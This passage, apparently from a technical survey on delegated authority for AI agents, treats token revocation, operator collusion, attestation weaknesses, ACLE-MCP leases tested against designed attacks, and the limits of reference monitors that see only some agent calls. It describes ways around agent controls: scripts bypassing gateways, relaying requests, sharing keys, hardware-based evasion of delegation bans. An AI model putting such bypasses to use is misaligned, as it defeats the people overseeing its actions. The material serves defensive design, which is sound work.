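The lifetimes in the next table all come from systems described earlier. AGENTCAP's sample tokens last 30 seconds. Access tokens in the AAuth draft's examples last one hour, and the draft recommends at most 24 hours for the tokens that identify agents. The last column assumes an agent that makes ten calls a second.

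| Token life | Further use on average | Further use at worst | Further calls at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 36,000 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 864,000 |

Now suppose the store also consults a status record every *p* seconds, and a withdrawal takes *d* seconds to reach that record. The longest further use is

min(L, p + d)

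With a revocation check every 60 seconds and negligible delay, the longest a one-hour token can keep working after it is revoked falls from an hour to a minute. The maximum for a 30-second token stays the same, because the token can expire before the next check, and its average falls only from 15 seconds to 12.5.

A budget of *b* calls limits the number of uses instead of the time. For an agent that makes *v* calls a second, the most calls it can make after the withdrawal is

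min(b, v(p + d), vL)

The budget is tighter than the status check when the agent makes more than *b*/(*p* + *d*) calls a second. With a budget of 50 and a check every minute, the two are equal at about 0.83 calls a second. The following table gives the worst case for a one-hour token under each limit by itself:

| Calls per second | Expiry only | Check every 60 seconds | Budget of 50 | Tightest limit |
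|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 360 | 6 | 50 | Status check |
| 1 | 3,600 | 60 | 50 | Budget |
| 10 | 36,000 | 600 | 50 | Budget |

When more than one operator is involved, the store has to count the calls, because B could ignore its own counter. The issuer also has to stop issuing new budgets once Ana has withdrawn the grant.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated these limits with an agent that made 100 calls per time step. After a withdrawal, the agent made 6,000 more calls with a token that lasted 60 steps, 2,400 with a check every 23 steps, and 50 with a budget of 50 calls. The simulator applies the same rules as the formulas, so these results confirm the arithmetic but give little evidence about real services.

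In another of Parakhin's simulations, slower agents in a chain of three delegations made an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls with budgets and 29.9 with expiry, so budgets gave no advantage.

Smaller budgets add overhead because an agent has to renew more often, every ten calls with a budget of ten compared with every 50 with a budget of 50. Parakhin also notes that an attacker can choose the most harmful calls within the budget. In Ana's job, one read is enough to copy the whole contract.

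### Chaudhuri's analysis of changing permissions

*On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control* (Chaudhuri, 2008) formally examines this delay in file systems where one server decides who may have access and issues capabilities, and a separate storage server checks them. The paper compares this arrangement with an ideal server that consults the current permissions at each operation.

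An implementation is safe if nothing can happen in it that couldn't happen with the ideal server, and secure if an attacker can't distinguish two situations that would look identical with the ideal server. A careful design passes both tests when permissions never change. As one precaution, it gives fake capabilities to users who lack access, because an outright refusal would let them discover their permissions without attempting an operation.

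Revocation breaks safety in three steps:

1. A user obtains a capability for a file.
2. An administrator removes the user's access.
3. The user presents the capability, and the storage server accepts it.

The ideal server would refuse the third step. Granting new access causes a subtler problem. A capability requested just before an administrator grants access is useless, but one requested just afterwards may work. The ideal server has no capabilities to request, so a program would behave the same in either case. This difference in the real system lets an attacker learn about the permissions, which breaks security.

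Chaudhuri restored safety by giving both servers a shared clock. Each capability expires at the next tick, and permission changes wait until then. The paper calls this a "midnight-shift scheme", after guards who change shifts at fixed times. Capabilities can have different lifetimes, as long as a change waits until every capability it affects has expired.

The scheme makes the permissions match the storage server's behaviour by delaying the withdrawal. If the clock ticked every hour, Ana's decision at 14:05 would take effect at 15:00. B could still read the contract for those 55 minutes, just as it could with a token that expired at 15:00, but the reads would no longer count as violations.

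Restoring security also required changing the ideal server. Anyone whose capability expires can tell that the clock has ticked and that pending permission changes have therefore taken effect. Chaudhuri gave each request to the ideal server a deadline, so late requests fail there too, and proved that the clock-based design is then secure. The proof assumes that the two servers share both secret keys and a clock. Operator C could arrange that more easily between its own machines than with another company's.

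### When the network splits

Suppose the store checks a status record on another company's server and loses its connection to that server. B then presents an unexpired certificate. The store has no way to check whether Ana has withdrawn it since the last check, so it must risk either accepting a withdrawn certificate or refusing a valid one.

If the store refuses grants when it can't reach the status server, an honest translator has to stop mid-job, and anyone who can take that server offline can halt every job that depends on it. If the store accepts grants it can't check, withdrawn ones keep working, and whoever benefits from them has a reason to keep the connection down.

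KYA-OS refuses a grant if a network failure prevents it from checking whether the grant has been withdrawn. An OAuth service that checks tokens locally accepts them until they expire, whether or not the network is working. As a compromise, an operator could accept grants for a fixed period after its last successful check. A call budget similarly lets an agent continue during the failure, but only until it uses up its remaining calls.

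The right choice depends on what the grant allows. A payment service should usually refuse, since a late payment is easier to correct than a wrong one. For financial operations, Parakhin recommends a stricter method in which the authority waits for every holder to confirm the withdrawal, but a single offline agent can then hold up the process.

Where the record is kept also determines which broken connection matters. With zCaps, the store keeps the record and can check it during a network split, but Ana can't add a withdrawal if she can't reach the store. With a forwarding object on operator A's machine, B loses access if the connection between A and B breaks.

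Thompson's *Composing capability security and conflict-free replicated data types* describes Brassica Chat, a prototype that prioritizes availability. Each member has a copy of the chat room and can write to it while offline. A certificate's revoked flag can change from false to true but never back, so the copies agree once the update has reached them all. Until then, some copies may accept actions that others ignore.

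To stop an expelled member's messages from arriving at all, every member who gave that person a live reference to their copy of the chat has to revoke it. Thompson therefore discourages connecting every copy to every other, even though more connections keep the chat running when members go offline. Temporary disagreement between copies is tolerable in a chat because a program can later correct the displayed conversation, but a payment service can't correct a completed transfer this way.

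### Data already read and effects already caused

Withdrawing access to the store doesn't remove the contract from B's machines. As Parakhin puts it, "Credential revocation does not revoke knowledge", and an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost. Once B has read the contract, a withdrawal can protect only later versions of it and the file where B was going to save the translation.

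Work already under way can also continue after a grant is withdrawn. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a job in a remote queue and makes a reservation with a provider. Its controller then cancels the task, receives a confirmation and revokes the agent's token, and the process exits. A remote worker can still take the job from the queue and complete the reservation. In MCP, cancellation is a request to stop, so a confirmation doesn't prove that the work has ended.

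Zhu and Wang's remedy first stops the issuer from creating more grants under the withdrawn authority. Each provider then installs a fence, after which it accepts no further effects under that authority. The protocol also tracks messages between providers, because two providers can both report empty queues while a message is in transit between them. It declares the withdrawal complete only if every provider's evidence agrees, and a lost connection or missing record makes the result "indeterminate".

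In tests with simulated effects, fences stopped late jobs, even after a restart, while cancellation alone and a cut-off at the issuer alone let them through. But the method needs every provider to cooperate, and Zhu and Wang can't certify a service that offers no way to inspect, block or time out its pending work. Effects that a provider accepted before its fence also stay in place.

Suppose the payment service queued B's 40-euro transfer at 14:04. If the service checks the grant again just before sending the money, Ana's withdrawal at 14:05 can stop the transfer. If it checked only when the request arrived, the transfer will go ahead, and Ana will have to ask B for a refund.

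## What still holds when the agent runs on a machine the grantor does not control?

Until Ana withdraws a grant, operator B decides how to use it. B chooses the software on its machines, can read their memory, and controls what they connect to. The document store can refuse a request that exceeds B's grant, but nobody outside B can see what happens to the contract after the store sends it.

The table compares seven guarantees under three arrangements. On one trusted platform, all programs run on a kernel or language runtime that everyone relies on. With separate operators, only cryptography protects each company from the others. Attestation adds a signed report of which code a machine has loaded, backed by that machine's processor. Every entry in the last column assumes that the processor and the reported code are sound.

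| Guarantee | One trusted platform | Separate operators | Separate operators with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforgeable references | Holds | Holds while keys and secret numbers stay secret | Holds, and the hardware can keep a key from the machine's own operator |
| Bound on direct access | Holds for each program | Holds for each operator as a whole, if the service that checks the grant is honest | Can hold for each attested program |
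| Bound on total authority | Holds for everything on the platform | Holds only for effects on honest services, after adding up the grants of everyone who might collude | Tighter, if the attested code limits its own connections |
| Confinement | Holds for programs the customer starts, apart from covert channels | Fails | Possible if the attested code includes everything that handles the data |
| Limits on onward sharing | Hold if an intermediary controls every exchange | Fail against a holder who relays requests or shares a key | Hold for the attested program, but not for anyone who receives its results |
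| Secrecy of data handed over | Holds inside a confined program, apart from covert channels | Fails once the other operator has the data | Possible on the same condition as confinement |
| Continued service | Holds only if the platform reserves memory and processor time | Fails, because any operator can switch off its machines | Fails for the same reason |

### A whole vat as one suspect

A capability platform stops one program from stealing another's references, but Ana can't count on that protection on operator B's machine. Miller considers a vat B that runs on a corrupted operating system or on hardware someone has tampered with. In his example, Alice, on vat A, gives Bob, on vat B, a reference to Carol, on a third machine. Betty, another object on vat B, then steals the reference from Bob.

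Theft is impossible in the object-capability model, but Alice can still apply the model by treating the theft as collusion between Bob and Betty on a correctly working vat. Carol would receive the same requests if Bob had willingly given Betty the reference, which the model allows. Whatever happens inside vat B, the vat can misuse only the references that others have given to any of its objects.

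This limit holds because other machines enforce it. To reach another object on Carol's machine, vat B would need that object's Swiss number or a signed grant to one of B's keys, and B can't compute either one. Alice's programmer can treat the whole vat as a single suspect object. The limit also applies when the operator is honest but the agent is misled, since an agent that obeys a line hidden in the contract can do no more with Ana's grants than a dishonest B could.

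Anyone who relies on an object also relies on the vat that runs it. Ana relies on her assistant, so she relies on operator A and on anyone who can alter A's machines. If A and B rent their machines from the same cloud company, a dishonest employee there might be able to use both operators' grants.

Unforgeability also depends on what each signature covers. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes a deployed system that separately signed a set of permissions and the request to use them. An attacker paired valid permissions with a different request. A single signature over both fixed the problem.

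### Two agents at operator B

Suppose Ana also hires an agent to send e-mail from her account to a client, and operator B hosts that agent too. Of the two agents, only the translator can read the contract and only the mail agent can write to the client from Ana's account, so each grant looks suitably narrow.

B controls the keys of both agents, so it can take the real terms from the contract, change the price, and send the result to the client from Ana's address. If *g(x)* is the set of requests that agent *x*'s grants allow, Ana has to assume that an operator with agents *x₁* to *xₙ* can make any request in

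G = g(x₁) ∪ g(x₂) ∪ … ∪ g(xₙ)

The symbol ∪ means union, so a request belongs to *G* if any one of the agents may make it. Grants along a single chain intersect, so they can only shrink, but grants to different agents at one operator add up. Ana also has to consider what B could achieve by combining requests, because neither agent's grant alone would have been enough to produce the altered contract.

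Keeping each agent's private key in a separate signing component doesn't help here, because that component also runs on B's machines.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation says this problem arises because nothing evaluates all of a delegate's active grants together when the delegate acts. AGENTCAP can refuse forbidden combinations because one policy engine issues every token. In Ana's job, the store receives only the request to read and the mail service receives only the request to send, so neither can detect the combination.

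Ana's assistant could check for it before issuing the second grant, but only if it knew that B hosts both agents, which a chain of zCaps doesn't show. This is a good reason to use verified identities like InterSAGE's cards, even when capabilities determine access.

### When B and C collude

Miller's limit applies only to references that lead to other machines, so it doesn't protect anything on the dishonest machine itself. If operator C, which runs the document store, colludes with B, Ana's read-only grant no longer limits B. C can show B all the documents she keeps there, let B change them, and leave B's requests out of its log.

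Ana was already relying on C not to misuse the documents, which it could have done without B's help. But B also has the mail grant, so together the two operators could e-mail any of her documents from her address.

A group of colluding operators can do anything to the data and programs on its own machines. On other machines, it can make any request that a grant to one of its members allows. The payment service belongs to neither B nor C, so it still enforces the 40-euro limit, and B and C can't produce a larger grant without Ana's signature. Even if operator A joined them, the payment service would refuse to pay more than Ana authorised her assistant to spend.

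Ana can't know in advance which operators will collude, but she can calculate the worst case for each group. She can also reduce the worst case by choosing a payment service that neither the store nor the translator runs. If C handled payments as well as documents, the limit on payments would depend on C's honesty too.

### Why confinement fails for a remote service

On her own computer, Ana could show that Translator would never send mail through Mailer, because no chain of references joined them. She can't trace the references of operator B's translation agent, which was running before she hired it and may have connections to B's logs, a model supplier and other customers' agents.

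Miller and Shapiro confine only a program that arrives as code and starts with references the customer chooses, as with the factory. They use the term "uncontrolled subject" for a service that is already running. Ana can add rules about how such a service uses her things, for example by giving it revocable access to the contract, but she can't make it give up connections it already has. Miller and Shapiro point out that removing those connections would violate the service's own security.

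A network protocol can't supply the missing information. Pluribus handles only messages between vats, so it controls only introduction, one of the four ways an object can get a reference. It can't show which references B's agent started with or what other objects B has created. Zagidulin and Caballero report that UCAN doesn't provide confinement either.

The bound on B's total authority is therefore incomplete. Ana can still list the requests that honest services would accept from B, but not what B might do with the text of the contract, such as selling the price to a competitor.

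### Bans on passing a grant on

Ana might want to forbid B from sharing its access. Suppose her assistant's certificate allowed only the translator to use the grant, and the store refused any further certificate that B signed for its legal-terms checker. B could still share the access in two ways:

- It could relay requests. The checker asks B for the contract, B reads it with its own key, and B sends the text on. The store receives an ordinary request from B.
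- It could share its key. The checker then signs requests as B, and the store can't tell the difference.

No token format would prevent this, because machines on the internet exchange only bits, and a private key consists of bits. The data diode fails between separate machines for the same reason. Once `low` sends its private key through, `high` can use every reference `low` has.

Miller mentions a partial exception called the Client Utility, a system that ties each capability to the channel it arrives on. If the channel is a physical wire, a machine can't give away its access to the wire by sending bits. But the machine could still relay requests, and Ana's operators don't share a wire.

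Bucci and colleagues argue that banning delegation makes systems less secure. In their example, Bob has permission to query and update a resource, and Alice would prefer that he not pass that permission on. Bob wants to run a program that only needs to query. If he can't grant it query access alone, the program has to use his secret, which also allows updates and probably gives access to other things. The log then records everything the program does under Bob's name.

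The Decentralized Identity Foundation calls a helper a "shadow delegate" when it works under an agent's grant without the user's permission. The helper has no more authority than the agent, but the log records only the agent.

The alternative is to let B delegate openly, as in Ana's chain of zCaps, so that the checker's access stays visible and separately revocable. Ana can still state a preference, such as keeping the contract within one company, which Zagidulin and Caballero call a "Please" rule. The store doesn't refuse requests that break the rule, but ideally the holder has a place to record why it didn't comply.

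Allowing onward grants gives an honest operator an easier and safer option than relaying or sharing keys, but it doesn't stop a dishonest one from hiding the checker. A ban would hinder a dishonest operator somewhat, because relaying takes time and requires B to stay online. A ban in B's commercial contract would also give Ana grounds for a complaint if she found out B had broken it. But a store that refuses onward grants can't detect whether B has stopped sharing or only stopped reporting it.

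### Wrong answers and missing answers

Miller divides correct behaviour into consistency and progress. An object is defensively consistent if it never gives a wrong answer to a well-behaved client, whatever its other clients do, as long as everything it relies on also stays consistent. Such an object may still fail to answer its clients.

Miller's example is a counter that reports how many times other programs have called it. Java's ordinary whole numbers have a maximum, and adding one to that maximum produces a negative number. A counter that stops with an error at the maximum can be defensively consistent, but one that returns the negative number isn't, because one client could call it so often that another receives a false count.

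Separate operators can achieve this kind of consistency. If B floods the document store with requests, a well-written store may become too busy to answer Ana, but it won't send her the wrong file. Miller considers guaranteed progress infeasible between machines on the internet. Progress is hard to guarantee even on one platform, where one program can use up the memory that another needs. Only a platform that controls each program's share of resources can prevent that.

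Miller accepts the compromise partly because an attacker often gains more from corrupting a result than from blocking it. A missing result is also easier to notice, especially when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly.

Defensive consistency protects a service from its clients and the clients from one another, but it doesn't protect a client from a bad service. Ana is B's client, so B can still send her a translation with a false liability clause. She could hire a second translator and compare the two versions, but she would have to pay twice and show the contract to another company.

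### Running B's program on Ana's platform

Ana could avoid relying on B's machines by running B's program on her own platform. Miller and Shapiro call such a controlled environment an arena. B keeps its existing connections, but the program it sends to represent it starts with access only to the contract and the draft. This restores confinement and keeps the contract secret, except for leaks through covert channels.

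B may not agree, because its program could be a trade secret and whoever runs Ana's platform might copy it. Miller notes that a supplier who cares about this will send code only to a platform it relies on to keep the code secret. If no platform is acceptable to both sides, they can't use this remedy.

Agreement is harder when B's program uses a language model. If the program calls a model on another company's servers, it needs a connection to that company, and the contract leaves Ana's platform in the first prompt. To run the model on Ana's platform, B would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Otherwise Ana would have to supply a model herself, as an operator can with TACIT. That arrangement may be good enough for an ordinary contract, but she would be buying only B's code and glossary, and the quality of the translation would depend largely on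 her model.

### What an attestation report proves

With attestation, both sides could rely on a machine that stays with B. The machine needs a trusted execution environment, which runs code in an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to prove that a remote agent's developer ran a particular safety check:

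1. The environment loads a public program that contains the safety check, and computes *m*, a hash of the program's code.
2. The program takes the user's input *x*, runs the agent under the safety check and produces a response *r*.
3. The environment signs a report that contains *m* and Hash(*x*, *r*).
4. The user calculates both values independently, using the public code for *m*, and compares them with the report. The user also checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider.

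Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. The user's check detected all 10 modified safety checks, all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered responses. Running the agent and its safety check this way took 25% to 38% longer, and producing a report added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent.

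The report covers the public program but not the agent, which the developer loads afterwards and keeps secret. If the public program has a flaw that lets the agent run arbitrary commands, the agent could bypass the safety check. The check also makes mistakes. The content filter in the tests found only 54% of unsafe material, and a dishonest developer can study its public code to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting such a report as proof of safety.

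This design wouldn't keep Ana's contract secret. It assumes that the developer may see the user's messages, and the agent in the tests sent its prompts to GPT-5.1 through an outside service. To confine the contract, the attested code would have to include everything that handles the text and block all other connections. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) calls for similarly broad protection, covering the model's computation, the agent's stored state, its use of tools and its messages to other agents. It also calls for customers to be able to verify which model, tools and other agents took part.

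Trusted hardware can also help people evade bans on sharing. Normally, someone who shares a key risks the other person using it for anything. Puddu, Lain and colleagues (2019), in *TEEvil*, built a service through which users could anonymously lease out their online accounts, with full or restricted access. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes keys that only a program inside the hardware can use, so the owner can rent out selected uses without handing over the key. A proposed countermeasure makes the holder prove that it knows the key directly and can use it without restriction, but B could pass that test and still relay requests.

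### ACLE-MCP's leases

An attestation report can go out of date. If Ana's assistant checks a report when it connects to B's server, B may be running different software by the time the assistant makes a call. B might have gone back to an older version with a known flaw, or started sending requests through another company.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, address this gap for remote MCP tools. OAuth still determines whether a client may use the server. For riskier calls, ACLE-MCP also issues a short-lived lease tied to the workload, meaning the particular running software that should carry out the call. Its rule is

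Allow ⇒ OAuth valid ∧ workload recently checked ∧ call within bounds

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the system may allow a call only if all three conditions hold. If B offered its translator as an MCP tool, a call would go like this:

1. The assistant's software sets the limits of the call. They include the tool, operation, object, ranges for the arguments, permitted side effects and any other services B may involve. They also state how strong the evidence about the workload must be.
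2. A verifier examines evidence from B's workload. It signs a result that gives the workload's identity and state, the time of the check and an expiry time.
3. A lease issuer combines this result with the assistant's OAuth details and the limits from step 1. The lease allows only what both sides' policies allow, and the issuer refuses if they conflict.
4. The assistant sends the call with the lease and proof that it holds the key named in the lease.
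5. A gate in front of the tool checks the OAuth token, the lease and the proof. It confirms that the workload matches the lease, that the verifier's check is recent enough and that the call stays within its limits. It also refuses a lease that someone has already used up.
6. The tool runs. For high-impact actions, the lease can require a receipt that ties the result to the request and to the verifier's check.

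A low-risk read can go ahead with OAuth alone if both sides' policies permit it.

### What the ACLE-MCP tests measured

Ding and colleagues compared five arrangements on four kinds of ordinary task and six kinds of attack, with ten runs of each. The attacks included calling the wrong tool, inserting an extra step and changing the meaning of a request during streaming. Every arrangement completed all the ordinary tasks. The last column gives the time within which 95% of normal calls finished.

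| Arrangement | Attacks blocked | 95% of normal calls finished within |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| OAuth, with attestation at connection | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Rules on each call's content and order, without attestation | 83.3% | 11.06 ms |
| Short-lived capability, without attestation | 66.7% | 11.57 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | 100% | 15.34 ms |

These results mainly show the value of checking what each call does, and they provide little evidence about attestation. Attestation at connection blocked none of the attacks, while rules without attestation blocked five of the six kinds.

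Another experiment is more informative. Ding and colleagues removed one part of ACLE-MCP at a time and ran the same 190 attacks against each version:

| Part removed | Attacks that got through | What they involved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| Proof of the sender's key | 20 | Replayed tokens and leases taken from another client |
| Check that the verifier's result is recent | 20 | Old results, and changes made after the check |
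| Attestation and matching of the workload | 30 | Compromised or substituted software |
| Limits on other services | 30 | Undeclared intermediaries and requests to a cloud's internal services |
| Receipts | 40 | Missing, forged or mismatched receipts |

Each check stopped attacks that the others missed. Ding and colleagues designed the attacks, so the counts don't measure how often these attacks would occur or succeed in practice.

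They also varied the maximum age of the verifier's result. A limit of 50 milliseconds blocked every attack that relied on a change after the check, 500 milliseconds blocked 60%, and five seconds blocked none. The exact percentages depend on the delays in the test, but they show why a check at connection offers so little protection. A very short limit may be impractical between companies. If a round trip between the assistant and B's server takes 100 milliseconds, a result with a 50-millisecond limit could expire before the call reaches the gate.

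The added delay was small, about 3 milliseconds or 25.7% more than OAuth alone. But the verifier was simulated in software on the same local system, with recent results already stored, so this figure doesn't include the time hardware attestation takes. A separate test with a software version of a security chip confirmed that the verifier could check the chip's signed reports, though those reports didn't cover every claim about the workload.

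### The remaining trust in hardware and code

ACLE-MCP relies on the verifier, the lease issuer, the gate and the software that sets the limits of each call. The tool's provider, or the platform it uses, controls the gate. If B can change the gate or bypass it, the lease guarantees nothing. ACLE-MCP can therefore protect Ana from someone who has replaced B's translation software but hasn't taken over the gate. As tested, it doesn't protect her from B. It also doesn't prove that approved software handles the contract properly.

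Ding and colleagues suggest that a provider could run the gate in a trusted execution environment. Ana could then check the gate's code as well, but someone would have to review that code and confirm that no other route leads to the tool. She would also have to rely on the hardware that signs the reports.

Attestation hardware has failed before. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with a chip's secret can forge a report that it is running any version of AMD's security firmware, including a fully updated one. According to Shen and Qin, AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action because the attack requires first exploiting a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. They demonstrated the attack on only one generation of processors.

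If B owns the machine, it can also attack the hardware physically. Shen and Qin describe Battering RAM, which uses a cheap device on the memory connection to access protected memory, and TEE.fail, which recovered an attestation key from an Intel system by monitoring memory traffic. Chip makers generally don't guarantee protection against physical attacks, because they designed these systems mainly to protect customers from a cloud company's software.

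*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that standard reports certify that the chip is genuine but don't show where the machine is. It proposes matching each report with another signed by the cloud provider, so a customer can confirm that the machine is in the provider's data centre. Ana would then rely on the cloud provider to keep B away from the hardware.

Miller argued in 2006 that attestation lowers the risk of spreading a trusted platform over several machines but doesn't remove the need to trust it. Machines that rely on one another's reports form a single logical platform, and each is a central point of failure for the rest. B would need to extract the secret from only one of its own Milan processors to send Ana convincing reports about software it wasn't running. She could refuse reports from that processor, but only after someone had discovered and published the flaw.

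## What can be enforced when a monitor sees only some of the calls?

Ana can use an attestation report to identify the gate that operator B has loaded, but a gate checks only the calls that reach it. The same is true of any monitor, a component that watches a program's actions and can refuse some of them. AGENTCAP's gateway and a document store that checks certificates are both monitors. Even a monitor that sees every action can't enforce every rule Ana might want, and one that sees only some can enforce fewer rules.

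### Always invoked, tamper-proof and small

A reference monitor is a monitor that checks every access (complete mediation), cannot be altered by the programs it controls, and is small enough for people to verify. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force.

A kernel can provide complete mediation on one computer, as the KeyKOS kernel did for keys. A gateway for tools provides it only if whoever deploys the gateway closes every route around it. One such route is a script that the agent writes and runs. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that defences built into an agent's framework cannot reach such a script.

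The wording of a rule can also leave gaps. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor enforces this rule only if the definition of "send" covers every way the system can send a message, and some of those ways may be hard to find.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees every step a program takes and can stop the program just before a bad step. Such a monitor has a record of past steps but no information about later ones, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

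Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety policies, which are rules whose violation is always recognisable at some finite point in a run. If *P* is the set of permitted runs and σ[..i] is the first *i* steps of a run σ, then *P* is a safety policy when

σ ∉ P ⇒ for some i, σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

In other words, every forbidden run contains a point after which nothing can put it right.

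| Rule | Safety policy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The translator never changes the contract | Yes | The first change is a violation, whatever follows |
| The assistant sends no outside mail after reading the contract | Yes | The first such message is a violation |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | However long the wait, an answer could still come |
| Outside mail reveals nothing about the contract | No | Checking it means comparing this run with others in which the contract was different |

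A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. If it blocks all outside mail after the assistant reads the contract, the assistant can't leak the text by mail, but it can't send harmless outside mail either. Schneider notes that tightening a rule this way never allows a run that the original safety policy would have forbidden, and in the extreme case the monitor forbids everything.

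Some safety policies remain out of reach because a monitor can't stop time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until enough time has passed.
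- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this, because the clock tick that breaks the rule is something it can only observe.

Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation is caused by an action the monitor can prevent. The monitor must also be able to compute whether any given partial run is acceptable, and a run with no actions must be acceptable. A program can always determine whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is written as a finite-state machine, but no program can do this for every rule written as a finite-state machine with an unlimited stack of memory.

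A payment service can refuse to pay B for a translation that arrives after 18:00, but no monitor can make B deliver it by then.

### What holding actions back adds

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extends what a monitor can do. A truncation automaton can only stop the run, like Schneider's monitor. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, and an insertion automaton can add actions. An edit automaton can do all of these, so it can hold an action back and release it later.

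A monitor is sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. A monitor that blocks everything may be sound, but it isn't transparent.

Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This rule isn't a safety policy, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment in a buffer and releasing it only when the confirmation arrives. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) reports that the infinite "renewal" properties, which edit automata can enforce, cover four of the six classes in a standard classification of rules.

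Holding back an action works only if the program can continue in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues note that delay usually changes the behaviour of interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they go on. If B confirms a job only after receiving the money, a monitor that holds the money until B confirms will wait forever.

### Ray's theorem for irreversible calls

Many of an agent's tool calls take effect at once and can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that must allow, block or replace each such call before it runs. Such a gate is transparent only if it never blocks or changes a call in a run that obeys the rule it enforces.

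The theorem states that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety policy and the gate's memory is enough to recognise the acceptable histories. (The rule must permit at least one run.)

Such a gate is enough for a safety policy because it tracks the history and refuses exactly those calls that would complete a violation.

For the converse, suppose a rule isn't a safety policy. Then some endless run is forbidden even though each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of a permitted run. A transparent gate has to allow every call in this run, because the calls so far could still be the start of a permitted run. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden run.

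The rule about payments and confirmations is Ray's own counterexample:

```
run 1:  pay, confirm
run 2:  pay, and never a confirm
```

The two runs are identical up to the point where the agent proposes the payment. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with the permitted run 1. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back in run 2. Neither substituting a different call nor deciding at random helps.

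Ana can get most of what she wants by reversing the order. "No payment until the translation is in the store" is a safety policy, since a payment made too early violates it immediately. The new order also shifts the risk to B, because B now has to do the work before being paid.

Spending limits are safety policies too. Ray describes one that caps the total an agent may send to each recipient in a day. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of *v* only if

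spent + v ≤ cap

The gate also needs a trusted clock for the current date. Ray shows that a program can check whether a set of rules of this kind could ever block anything. If the rules use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can decide this for every set of rules.

The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct facts. A counter can add up transfers exactly, but a rule against mailing personal data usually relies on a fallible model to identify what is personal. Ray tested two such gates on 949 AgentDojo cases with a small local agent. One cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The other blocked 12% of calls and left 30 attacks successful.

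Blocking also changed what the agents did next. In a separate comparison of 389 cases run with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it.

### When part of the run is out of sight

These results all assume that the monitor sees every action the rule mentions. Ligatti and colleagues list unobserved actions among the cases where a monitor may fail, and Basin and colleagues require every action to be visible, even those that nobody can prevent. Ana's operators don't meet that condition, because each service receives only its own calls.

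Let σ be everything that has happened so far and π(σ) the part that one monitor has seen, called the projection of the run. If the monitor has seen *w*, the possible histories are

C(w) = {σ : π(σ) = w, and σ has not yet broken the rule}

The agent now proposes a visible action *a*. To be sound, the monitor has to

allow a only if σa obeys the rule for every σ in C(w)

The monitor must refuse an action if even one possible history would make it a violation. This is enough for soundness as long as only visible actions can complete a violation.

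A monitor that sees only some of the calls must sometimes refuse harmless actions if it is to prevent every violation. Suppose two histories look the same to the monitor, but an action *a* is harmless after one and a violation after the other. The monitor receives the same input both times, so whatever algorithm it uses, it has to give the same answer. If it allows *a*, it permits a violation and isn't sound, and if it refuses, it blocks a harmless action and isn't transparent. Supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering, studies the same problem for controllers that can sense and prevent only some of a system's events.

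A monitor can't block an action it doesn't see. If such an action could complete a violation, the monitor can enforce the rule only by refusing any earlier visible action that would leave the run one unseen step from that violation. If unseen actions alone can break the rule, the monitor can't enforce it.

The example for each case is the rule against sending outside mail after reading the contract. The table applies when the assistant might take an action the monitor can't see at any time.

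| What the monitor sees | What it must refuse | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and mail | Outside mail after a read | It blocks only violations |
| Mail only | All outside mail | It also blocks mail when the assistant hasn't read the contract |
| Reads only | Every read of the contract | The assistant can't do the job |
| Neither | It has nothing to refuse | Nothing enforces the rule |

Least authority makes a monitor's partial view more useful. If the assistant has no reference to the contract and can't get one, it can't have read the contract, so a monitor that sees only mail can allow every message. Each reference that Ana withholds rules out some unseen actions that the monitor would otherwise have to account for.

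### A 100-euro limit across three payment services

Suppose Ana wants her agents to spend at most 100 euros a day in total, and they can pay through three services that don't share records. If *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* are the amounts each service has paid out today, her rule is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 100

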